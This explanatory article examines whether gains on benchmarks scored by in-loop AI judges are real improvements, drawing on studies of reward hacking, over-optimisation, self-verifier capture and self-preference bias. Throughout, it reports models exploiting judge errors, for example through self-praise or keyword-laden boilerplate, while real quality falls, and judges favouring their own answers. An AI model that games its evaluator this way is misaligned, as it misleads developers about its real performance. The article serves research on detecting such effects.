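# Testing whether gains on self-judged benchmarks are real gains in instruction-following

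## What a self-judged benchmark is and why its gains are in doubt

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of AI systems use benchmarks to compare systems and to check whether a change has improved one. Some tasks, such as writing an essay or drawing a picture from a description, have no answer key, and paying people to grade thousands of such outputs is slow and expensive. Developers have therefore handed much of this grading to AI models called judges, which score outputs or choose between them.

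Many developers also use a judge to improve a system. They train the system towards outputs that the judge scores highly, let the judge pick the best of several candidates, or have the system rewrite its output in response to the judge's criticism. A judge used in any of these ways is an in-loop judge. A self-judged benchmark is one scored by the in-loop judge or by the evaluated system itself. A higher score on such a benchmark may mean that the outputs follow instructions better, or only that they suit the judge better.

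*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of reports, says it is increasingly common for a language model to score its own writing, sometimes unintentionally, because two parts of a project use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

### Constraints and judges

In such a test, following an instruction means satisfying its constraints. A constraint is a single checkable requirement, such as a length limit or an object that must appear in a picture. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ask a chatbot for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then ask for a rewrite with the instruction "Start every sentence with the letter A." The letter requirement is a constraint because a few lines of code can check it, but "engaging" is not, because two careful readers can disagree about it. Image prompts also contain constraints.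 Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), who built an image model named UniCorn, use the prompt "A photo of seven frogs are on the lake", which has three: the animals are frogs, there are seven of them, and they are on a lake. A picture of six frogs fails this prompt even if it is beautiful.

Judges work in two main formats. In single-answer grading the judge reads one output and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison it reads two outputs for the same instruction and picks one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted the drawback of each: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much they miss. With GPT-5 as the judge and 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, single scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and direct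 comparison on 3.9%. Choosing by single score captured 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one; choosing by direct comparison captured 61.2%. (The set includes 500 easy pairs, which flatter the overall figures.)

Judges also make systematic errors. In the 2023 tests, they tended to favour the first answer and longer answers, and some seemed to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Even so, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed.

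### Three loops in which a judge steers a system

In a training loop, the system produces outputs, the judge scores them, and the developer adjusts the system's internal weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In self-rewarding training, the system and the judge are the same model. The developer may also use this judge for the final evaluation, but can avoid doing so by using a separate model. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained unified multimodal models, which both read and draw images, by having the reading part of each model score the pictures from the drawing part. It took the final scores from a separate model, QwenVL-2.5. On CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, the score of the model BAGEL rose from 82.18 to 86.55.

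Changing the judge did not remove every doubt in that case. On the benchmark's complex prompts, the score rose from 83.32 to 88.69 with QwenVL-2.5 as the judge, but only from 43.10 to 44.41 on an older, specialised metric. Jin and colleagues say this is because older metrics parse a prompt's logic poorly. That is plausible, but two modern vision-language judges may also share some errors.

Selection does not change a model's weights. The system produces several candidates and the judge picks one, a procedure known as best-of-n. The candidates may be answers, versions of a model or versions of its prompt. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used selection to search for good prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the candidate prompts and compared their outputs in pairs. On open-ended questions, the same model also gave the final score, from 1 to 5, with access to the dataset's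 reference answer. Wu and colleagues noted this circularity and rescored the results with judges from other model families, and the gain persisted. Their multiple-choice tasks avoided the problem in final scoring because they were scored by accuracy.

In the remaining loop, revision, a judge criticises an output, the system rewrites it, and the cycle repeats. The judge also becomes the evaluator almost by default, because it scores every draft and the rising scores look like progress. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays over five rounds of editing, and paid human annotators to grade the same essays on the same rubric. The in-loop judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The divergence was smaller with GPT-4.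 When an identical copy of the judge saw each essay without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation in that experiment therefore came from the judge's place in the loop, not from the choice of model alone.

The information given to the judge also matters in a revision loop. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that was not given the constraints. The revised answers followed instructions less well than the first drafts, and the decline grew with each round.

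### UniCorn: one model draws the picture and reads it

UniCorn reports a self-judged score alongside other scores. Han and colleagues had BAGEL write 5,000 image prompts, draw eight pictures for each, and score every picture from 0 to 10. They discarded a prompt if its best picture scored below 7. They then trained the model on the best pictures. They also used material from the same process to train it to recover the prompt from a picture, reproduce its own verdict as judge, and turn a weaker picture into a better one.

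The self-judged evaluation is UniCycle, which Han and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The model draws a picture from a prompt, then looks at its own picture and answers questions about it, such as how many frogs there are. A text-only judge compares these answers with the prompt and a reference answer. The "hard" score is the share of prompts for which every answer is right.

The paper contradicts itself about which model is that text-only judge. The main text names Qwen3-235B-A22B, a separate model, but an appendix gives the job to the multimodal model itself, UniCorn. Either way, UniCorn is the only model that looks at the picture, so the contradiction matters less than it may seem. If the prompt asks for seven frogs and UniCorn draws six but counts seven, the picture still passes.

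| Evaluation | Who examines the picture | BAGEL | UniCorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniCycle, hard score | the evaluated model itself | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| TIIF, short prompts | QwenVL2.5-72B | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| TIIF, long prompts | QwenVL2.5-72B | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| CompBench | not named | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| OneIG | not named | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| WISE | not named | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| DPG | not named | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| GenEval | "automated metrics", not named | 78.0 | 82.0 |

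TIIF, an instruction-following benchmark for image models, is therefore the only evaluation with a clearly separate judge. CompBench probably has one too, because BAGEL's results there are identical in every category to those Jin and colleagues obtained with QwenVL-2.5 as the judge.

UniCycle shows the largest gain, 9.9 points, but this gain deserves a closer look because UniCorn was trained to recover prompts from its own pictures, which is close to what UniCycle tests. The score could rise because the pictures improved or because the model learned to read its pictures in the way the prompt suggests.

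Han and colleagues also trained BAGEL on data that a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had helped to construct. This variant did slightly better than UniCorn on TIIF (74.4 against 73.8) and OneIG (44.9 against 42.6), and one point worse on WISE, but it reached only 40.0 on UniCycle. They take this as evidence that self-play coordinates the model's two abilities in a way that outside supervision does not. We would expect the same pattern if the two variants generated images about equally well and UniCorn had become more lenient when assessing its own. People could settle which explanation is right by judging the images themselves.

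### Three explanations of a higher score

The outputs may really be better. UniCorn's gain on TIIF supports this because a separate model did the judging, although the gain is much smaller than on UniCycle. It is less clear whether counting improved. CompBench's numeracy score rose by 13.1 points and GenEval's counting score rose from 0.76 to 0.80, but Han and colleagues list counting among the tasks on which they saw no significant improvement.

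The outputs may instead fit the judge's errors. Every judge passes some outputs that it should fail, and a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep those too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an account of running such loops in production, describes a search that actively exploited the judge's errors. There is direct evidence for image models. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a model on its own estimate of whether each picture matched its prompt. That estimate rose while GenEval results fell, by 7.6 points with the judge fixed and by 9.4 when training could also change the judge. The pictures still looked coherent but followed their prompts less closely. For example, a cat that should have faced the window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

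A judge that agrees with people four times in five may not be good enough, because that agreement rate comes from outputs that no one had optimised against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) states that "evaluation ability and optimization utility are different capabilities." In its experiments, the safest output was the first one, before any feedback from the judge. Landesberg found a related gap even without repeated optimisation. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts drawing better answers than others. A loop that picks among answers to one prompt depends on the lower correlation. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026)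 distinguishes tests of judges on fixed outputs, on outputs optimised against the judge, and across retraining of the judge.

Finally, the gain may be luck. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a system on 200 prompts, and each version has a true pass rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of the ten will on average score about 5 points above its true rate (less if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts). Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing a version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as Wu and colleagues did when they split their data in half. Luck is a weak explanation for UniCorn's 9.9-point gain on UniCycle, because the benchmark has 1,401 prompts and the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.9 points.

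These explanations do not exclude one another. As a rough accounting:

observed gain = real improvement + fit to the judge's errors + luck

The first term can be negative, as it was for Chen and Pan, while the sum stays positive. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a gain remains without the other two terms than whether the gain is real or fake.

### The steps of the test

The tester freezes the old and new systems and gives both the same instructions, none of which were used in the optimisation. Ordinary code checks every constraint that code can check. A judge that had no role in the loop, preferably from another model family, scores the outputs again. The tester also measures how much the in-loop judge favours its own model and how many failing outputs it passes. Human raters then compare the two outputs for each instruction without knowing which system produced which. They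 choose the one that better satisfies the constraints, using general quality only to break ties. Finally, the tester subtracts the new system's win rate among the human raters from its win rate with the in-loop judge on the same pairs.

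## How optimisation raises a judge's score without improving the outputs

Suppose a judge passes or fails each output, and a benchmark reports the share that pass. Some of the passed outputs satisfy their instructions. The others fail them, and the judge passed them by mistake. The pass rate adds the two groups together, and it depends on three rates. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that really satisfy their instructions. The true acceptance rate is the share of those satisfying outputs that the judge passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of failing outputs that it passes. Therefore:

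pass rate = accuracy × true acceptance rate + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

This holds for any judge and any system, because it only counts outputs. The pass rate alone does not show which of the three rates has changed.

### A gain of 15.6 points with 1.2 points of improvement

Here is an invented case in which optimisation barely improves a system but doubles the false acceptance rate.

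| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 52% |
| True acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 60% |
| Satisfying outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | 45.0% | 46.8% |
| Failing outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Pass rate | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Outputs that the judge classifies correctly | 80.0% | 66.0% |

If the false acceptance rate had stayed at 30%, the new pass rate would have been 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.30, or 61.2%. Better outputs therefore explain 1.2 points of the gain, and the judge's extra mistakes explain the other 14.4. (The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. With false acceptance already at 60%, the same improvement in accuracy adds only 0.6 points.)

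The last row of the table matters for anyone who relies on an old validation of a judge. Before optimisation, this judge classified 80% of outputs correctly. A developer might measure the two acceptance rates then and later use them to correct the new score. Solving the identity for accuracy gives (pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate). With the old rates, the new pass rate of 75.6% implies an accuracy of 76%, but the real accuracy is 52%.

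Optimisation can raise a judge's false acceptance rate without changing the judge, because the rate also depends on the kinds of failures being judged. Suppose the judge passes 10% of obvious failures, such as a picture of the wrong animal, and 70% of subtle ones, such as a cat that faces the wrong way. The false acceptance rate is then 30% if a third of the failures are subtle, and 60% if five in six are. Training that rewards every pass tends to shift the mix towards subtle failures, because it reinforces the failures that the judge passes.

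Optimising against a faulty judge can still improve the outputs at first. If the system in the "before" column retries until the judge passes an output, its pass rate rises by 40 points to 100%, and its accuracy rises by 25 points to 75% (45 ÷ 60). Accuracy rises because the judge is three times as likely to pass a satisfying output as a failing one. With a pass-or-fail judge, the search stops at the first pass, but with graded scores it can continue among outputs that already pass.

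### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model is optimised further against a judge. Their judges were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, and then optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller judges. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept rising.

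Two formulas describe the gold score R, measured as the change from the starting system:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the system from where it began. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the optimised system's outputs have become than they were under the original system. An unchanged system has a distance of zero. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 0.8 when the judge picks the best of 4 outputs, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

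The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves with distance, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. Any larger n would raise the score but make the outputs worse. In the reinforcement-learning formula, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). That formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still held.

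Independent, normally distributed noise in the judge's score cannot explain the fall. With such noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. If the noise had half the variance of true quality, each extra point of score would bring two thirds of a point of quality on average. A fall in quality requires noise that is not normal or not independent of quality, or systematic errors that the search can exploit.

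The curves are useful for their shape, but a tester cannot use them to calculate how inflated a particular score is, because α and β are fitted to gold scores, which the tester does not have. The distance is also no use for comparing two methods, since reinforcement learning moves a system much further than best-of-n for the same gain. The gold scores also came from a model, so the experiment measured how one model's scores depart from another's. Larger judges and more training data for the judge both gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4 win rates. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have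 made it worse.

### The same divergence with newer judges

Developers now often train models using rubrics. Each rubric lists criteria for answering one question, and a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three outside judges from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

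Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's reward kept climbing while the outside judges' reward levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

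This share differs slightly from the false acceptance rate because it counts wrong verdicts among new passes, so it can also rise when the model runs out of real improvements. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest that the answers did get worse under the weak judge. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong judge it was still rising at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a simpler quantity, the "overclaim fraction", the fraction of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge from another family rejects.

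The gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B before training gave little indication of how large it would become. Going by the outside panel's majority, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria on answers from the untrained model, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Over the whole of training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B.

Even with a good judge, the rubric itself can also be a problem. Outside judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge only when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less factually accurate. A system can therefore genuinely improve on the listed requirements while getting worse in ways that no requirement covers.

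### Self-verifier capture: exploiting and rewriting the judge

In the experiments so far, the judge was a separate model with fixed weights. In a unified image model, the part that judges a picture can share weights with the part that draws it, so an update meant for the generator can also alter the judge. Chen and Pan designed their training experiment to separate this effect, called rewriting, from exploiting, in which the judge stays fixed and the generator learns to produce pictures that the judge wrongly passes.

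Scale-RAE, the model trained in this experiment, has about 3.9 billion parameters and combines a language model with an image generator. Each prompt was a caption from a public photo collection, and the model generated 12 pictures for it from different random starting points. The language model then assessed whether each picture matched the prompt, and the strength of its "Yes" was the reward. Training made pictures with above-average rewards more likely. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and there were five runs for each condition.

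The experiment had a two-by-two design. The judge either shared its weights with the generator, so that they changed during training, or kept its original weights. The generator had the same trainable capacity in both cases. The reward was either the judgement about the prompt or a control that involved no such judgement. For the control, Chen and Pan added noise to a finished picture and rewarded the model for how well it could predict how to get back to that picture when given the prompt. They evaluated the trained models on GenEval and DPG-Bench, two benchmarks of how well pictures match prompts, neither of which influenced the training.

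| Reward | Judge's weights | GenEval, change in points | DPG-Bench, change in points | Variety of pictures (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Match with the prompt | shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Recovery from noise | frozen | −0.3 | not reported | 0.60 |
| Recovery from noise | shared | −0.2 | not reported | 0.56 |

The fall of 7.6 points is about a seventh of the original model's GenEval score of 49.5. Because the judge was frozen, the loss came entirely from the model exploiting it. Human raters who compared the pictures blind also found that the original model's pictures matched the prompts better than those made after training.

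The extra 1.8 points lost with a shared judge would be weak evidence of rewriting on their own, so Chen and Pan also tested the judge directly. Before training, they assembled 300 prompts, each with one picture that satisfied it and one that did not. They measured how often the judge scored the satisfying picture higher. The original judge did so with a probability of 0.812, against 0.5 for guessing. After training, the shared judge's probability had fallen to 0.630 (the median of five runs, which ranged from 0.610 to 0.669). It was lowest, at 0.585, when the unsuitable picture nearly satisfied the prompt.

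The judge deteriorated as a side effect of training the generator, because the generator's updates changed weights that both used. The training did not reward the judge for becoming lenient. Chen and Pan had blocked the direct path by which an update could raise the reward through the judge's weights. The gap between the model's rising scores for its own pictures and the scores from outside scorers was wider in every run with a shared judge than in any run with a frozen one. If sharing made no difference, that complete separation would occur by chance once in 252 times.

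#### A frozen judge becomes stale

The frozen judge still scored 0.812 on the 300 fixed prompts at the end of training, because neither its weights nor the test had changed. Chen and Pan also compared its verdicts on the model's new pictures with the average of three outside scorers of image quality and prompt match, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Some of that fall could have occurred because scores vary less once most pictures score highly. A developer who rechecked the judge on the original test set would not have seen the fall.

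Retraining the judge on its own labels did not solve the problem. Chen and Pan ran five rounds of 2,000 steps, retraining the judge between rounds on current pictures with those labels. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

#### What the control reward establishes

The control runs changed GenEval scores by no more than chance would, even though they made the model's pictures much less varied, so training as such does not damage prompt-following. Chen and Pan conclude that capture is specific to judging meaning. The evidence for that stronger claim is thinner, because the control reward rose by only 0.2 during training, against 3.79 for the shared judge of meaning, and so had little room to be inflated.

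#### Attempts to contain the damage

A common safeguard adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths with five runs each. They counted a run as successful if the model's own reward rose by at least 1.9 and the outside scorers' rating fell by no more than 0.17. None of the 35 runs met both conditions. The damage remained under weak penalties, and strong ones prevented learning. Chen and Pan took the 1.9 threshold from the result of their own remedy, which favours that remedy in the comparison. Gao and colleagues had found something similar in text, where the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The reason is fairly clear in the image experiment. The pictures the judge overrated were not unusual for the original model, so a penalty on unusual outputs did not single them out.

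Chen and Pan let the judge follow the generator for 250 steps, then froze it and had the three outside scorers rate one picture in 16 from then on. With these outside ratings, the GenEval score reached 54.4, compared with 44.9 with the frozen judge alone. Adding rewards for partly noised pictures and choosing more carefully which pictures to send to the outside scorers raised it to 60.2.

The GenEval score was lower when the outside scorers rated every picture and replaced the model's own verdict (51.5) than when they rated a quarter of the pictures (53.1). Yet the outside scorers' rating rose most when they rated every picture, by 1.39, compared with 0.12 when they rated one in 16. Supplying the reward had made them in-loop judges, so their scores also overstated the improvement.

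The basic failure also appeared in a second model, Show-o2, which lost 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench. That test used only a judge frozen after the 250-step warm-up, so all the evidence for rewriting comes from Scale-RAE.

### Which errors a loop exploits

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a system may exploit only a few of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. They took 14 kinds of answer from earlier research, all of which contain no mathematics but are marked as correct by some judges.

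Their prediction is based on the product of two rates, how often the model produces a flaw and how often the judge accepts it, because training can reinforce the flaw only if both happen. This product is the flaw's "exposure", the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers at each training step. The flaw's contribution to the score under the pass-rate identity would be calculated the same way, as the share of outputs that have the flaw times the judge's false acceptance rate for it.

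Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. In four further runs, the judge accepted the winning flaw less often than the competing flaw (61% against 90% in one pairing, 69% against 86% in the other), but the model produced the winning flaw 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. Exposure predicts only which flaw takes hold first. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more readily later displaced the first one.

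A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge had a measured accuracy of 0.979, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had fine-tuned it from a judge that scored 0.933, which the model exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge was far more likely to accept the particular flaws the model was producing.

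Difficulty also mattered, as the model exploited a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts only one answer, its score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the judge accepts six, each scores only about 0.5 standard deviations above it. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. The same arithmetic should apply to instructions with many constraints, where fully correct outputs are rare, although Lyu and colleagues did not test that.

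The researchers had to plant the flaws before training by mixing them into the fine-tuning examples. The untouched model produced answers with these flaws only 19 times in 174,760, and runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore predicts which flaw the model will come to exploit when several are available, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

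Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the weakness into the judge instead. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of these four biases on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score, which they recorded separately, fell or stalled.

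The damage extended to instruction-following. The original model scored 31.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, and training with an unbiased judge raised this to 33.3. Training with a bonus for particular words or for a format lowered it to 27.3, and a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. Yet the self-praising model scored higher than the model trained without bias, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers in pairs. The harm can therefore go undetected even when a different judge scores the outputs.

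The model began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, whereas self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces it by accident, which makes its bonus easier to find. This is only a pattern across six cases, but it fits the finding about exposure that a system first exploits errors close to what it already does. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in the two settings without exploitation.

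The judging errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment were ordinary ones that nobody had planted. Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the most common error, at 32.9%, was to pass an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. Judges also credited claims that an answer had implied but never stated, and accepted material on the right topic that did not make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in almost the same proportions, but less often. Training increased the number of errors without changing their mix. The most common error is a good reason to test each constraint separately, because a judge that passes "seven frogs on a lake" as a whole may have checked for the frogs but not the lake.

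Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions of a document-reviewing system. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the system's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the system open every explanation with standard wording full of terms that this judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding problems did not change.

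The size of that jump is uncertain because it comes from a single run, and the suites scored this way have fewer than 20 cases each. No set smaller than 65 cases can produce both percentages, so the two figures probably come from different subsets. The direction is easier to believe, because the same account reports that this judge had also failed sound explanations for lacking an expected phrase. The new wording may therefore have let some sound explanations pass as well as poor ones. In that case, the true acceptance rate also rose, and the score rose even though the system was no better at finding problems.

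## Measuring whether a judge favours its own model

A judge that favours its own model's outputs can inflate a score without any optimisation. Counting how often it picks those outputs does not reveal this bias, because they may really be better.

Suppose a model compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 75 times. If its answers are better in 70 of the pairs, it has given itself 5 wins too many, not 25. Even the 5 is a net figure. The judge may have recognised 63 of its 70 better answers and also picked 12 of its 30 worse ones, which makes 12 undeserved wins and 7 missed ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as a formula:

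net bias = share of own answers that are worse × rate of picking them − share that are better × rate of rejecting them

Undeserved wins can come from a judge's self-preference or from poor judging. Researchers have tried several ways of finding out how many come from each.

### Early measurements without a control

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied models that repeatedly criticised and rewrote their own outputs. For each output they subtracted its measured quality from the score that the model gave it. They summarised these errors with two statistics. The mean error shows how far the model overrates its outputs on average. The other statistic, distance skewness, shows how lopsided the errors are:

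distance skewness = 1 − Σ|eᵢ − eⱼ| ÷ Σ|eᵢ + eⱼ|

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the errors on two outputs, and the sums run over all pairs. The skewness is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model overrates every output by the same amount. It can reveal asymmetry in the errors even when their mean is zero. For instance, if a model overrates one output by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 point each, the mean error is zero but the skewness is one third.

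Xu and colleagues tested six models on translation, constrained text generation and mathematical reasoning. The bias grew over the rounds of revision, even as the text became more fluent. Larger models showed less bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it. However, neither statistic compares a model's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs, so a judge that scores all models' outputs too generously would appear to favour its own.

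*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right, about 95% of the strongest models' votes for themselves were correct.

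That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model whose own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs could get the same result by choosing its own answer every time. The pairs in which the model's own answer is wrong are more informative. In those pairs, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over a right one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

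Even an 86% rate does not prove favouritism, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answers are correct, and so might pick a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

### Other models' wrong answers as a control

Roytburg and colleagues tested that possibility directly. They took each case in which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked the judge again. Their estimate of self-preference is the rate at which the judge picked its own worse answers minus the rate at which it picked the replacements. In the example above, the judge picked 40% of its own worse answers. If it also picked 35% of other models' worse answers, self-preference accounts for only 5 of the 40 points. Since 30% of the judge's answers are worse, those 5 points add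 1.5 points to its win rate.

The experiment reproduced four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but the excess remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset.

It would be a mistake to conclude that only a tenth of the problem is real for every judge. The average counts all combinations equally, so those in which a judge voted against itself offset those in which it favoured itself. The results on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots, show how much judges differ:

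| Judge | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
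| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

The smallest model's judgements were close to chance, whoever had written the answer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made far fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to make one in its own favour. Ranking these two judges for self-preference by the uncontrolled rate would put them in the wrong order.

The control has two weaknesses. On AlpacaEval, a panel of three other models decided which answers were worse, so the panel's errors carry over into the estimate. Two answers can also lose to the same reference by very different margins. This may explain an odd result for GPT-4, which voted for its own losing news summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' losing summaries. Those other summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better. Roytburg and colleagues checked for such mismatches by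 restricting the comparison to models of similar ability, and separately to answers with the same error, and their conclusions did not change.

Some of the lost significance is also due to small samples. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics, but on only 29 problems, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051).

Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. But Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this with the control in place, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

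### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to give the judge pairs of equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

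Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often the judge chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they gave the same judge equal pairs written by other models, labelled one answer in each pair the target, and recorded how often the judge chose the target both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the baseline.

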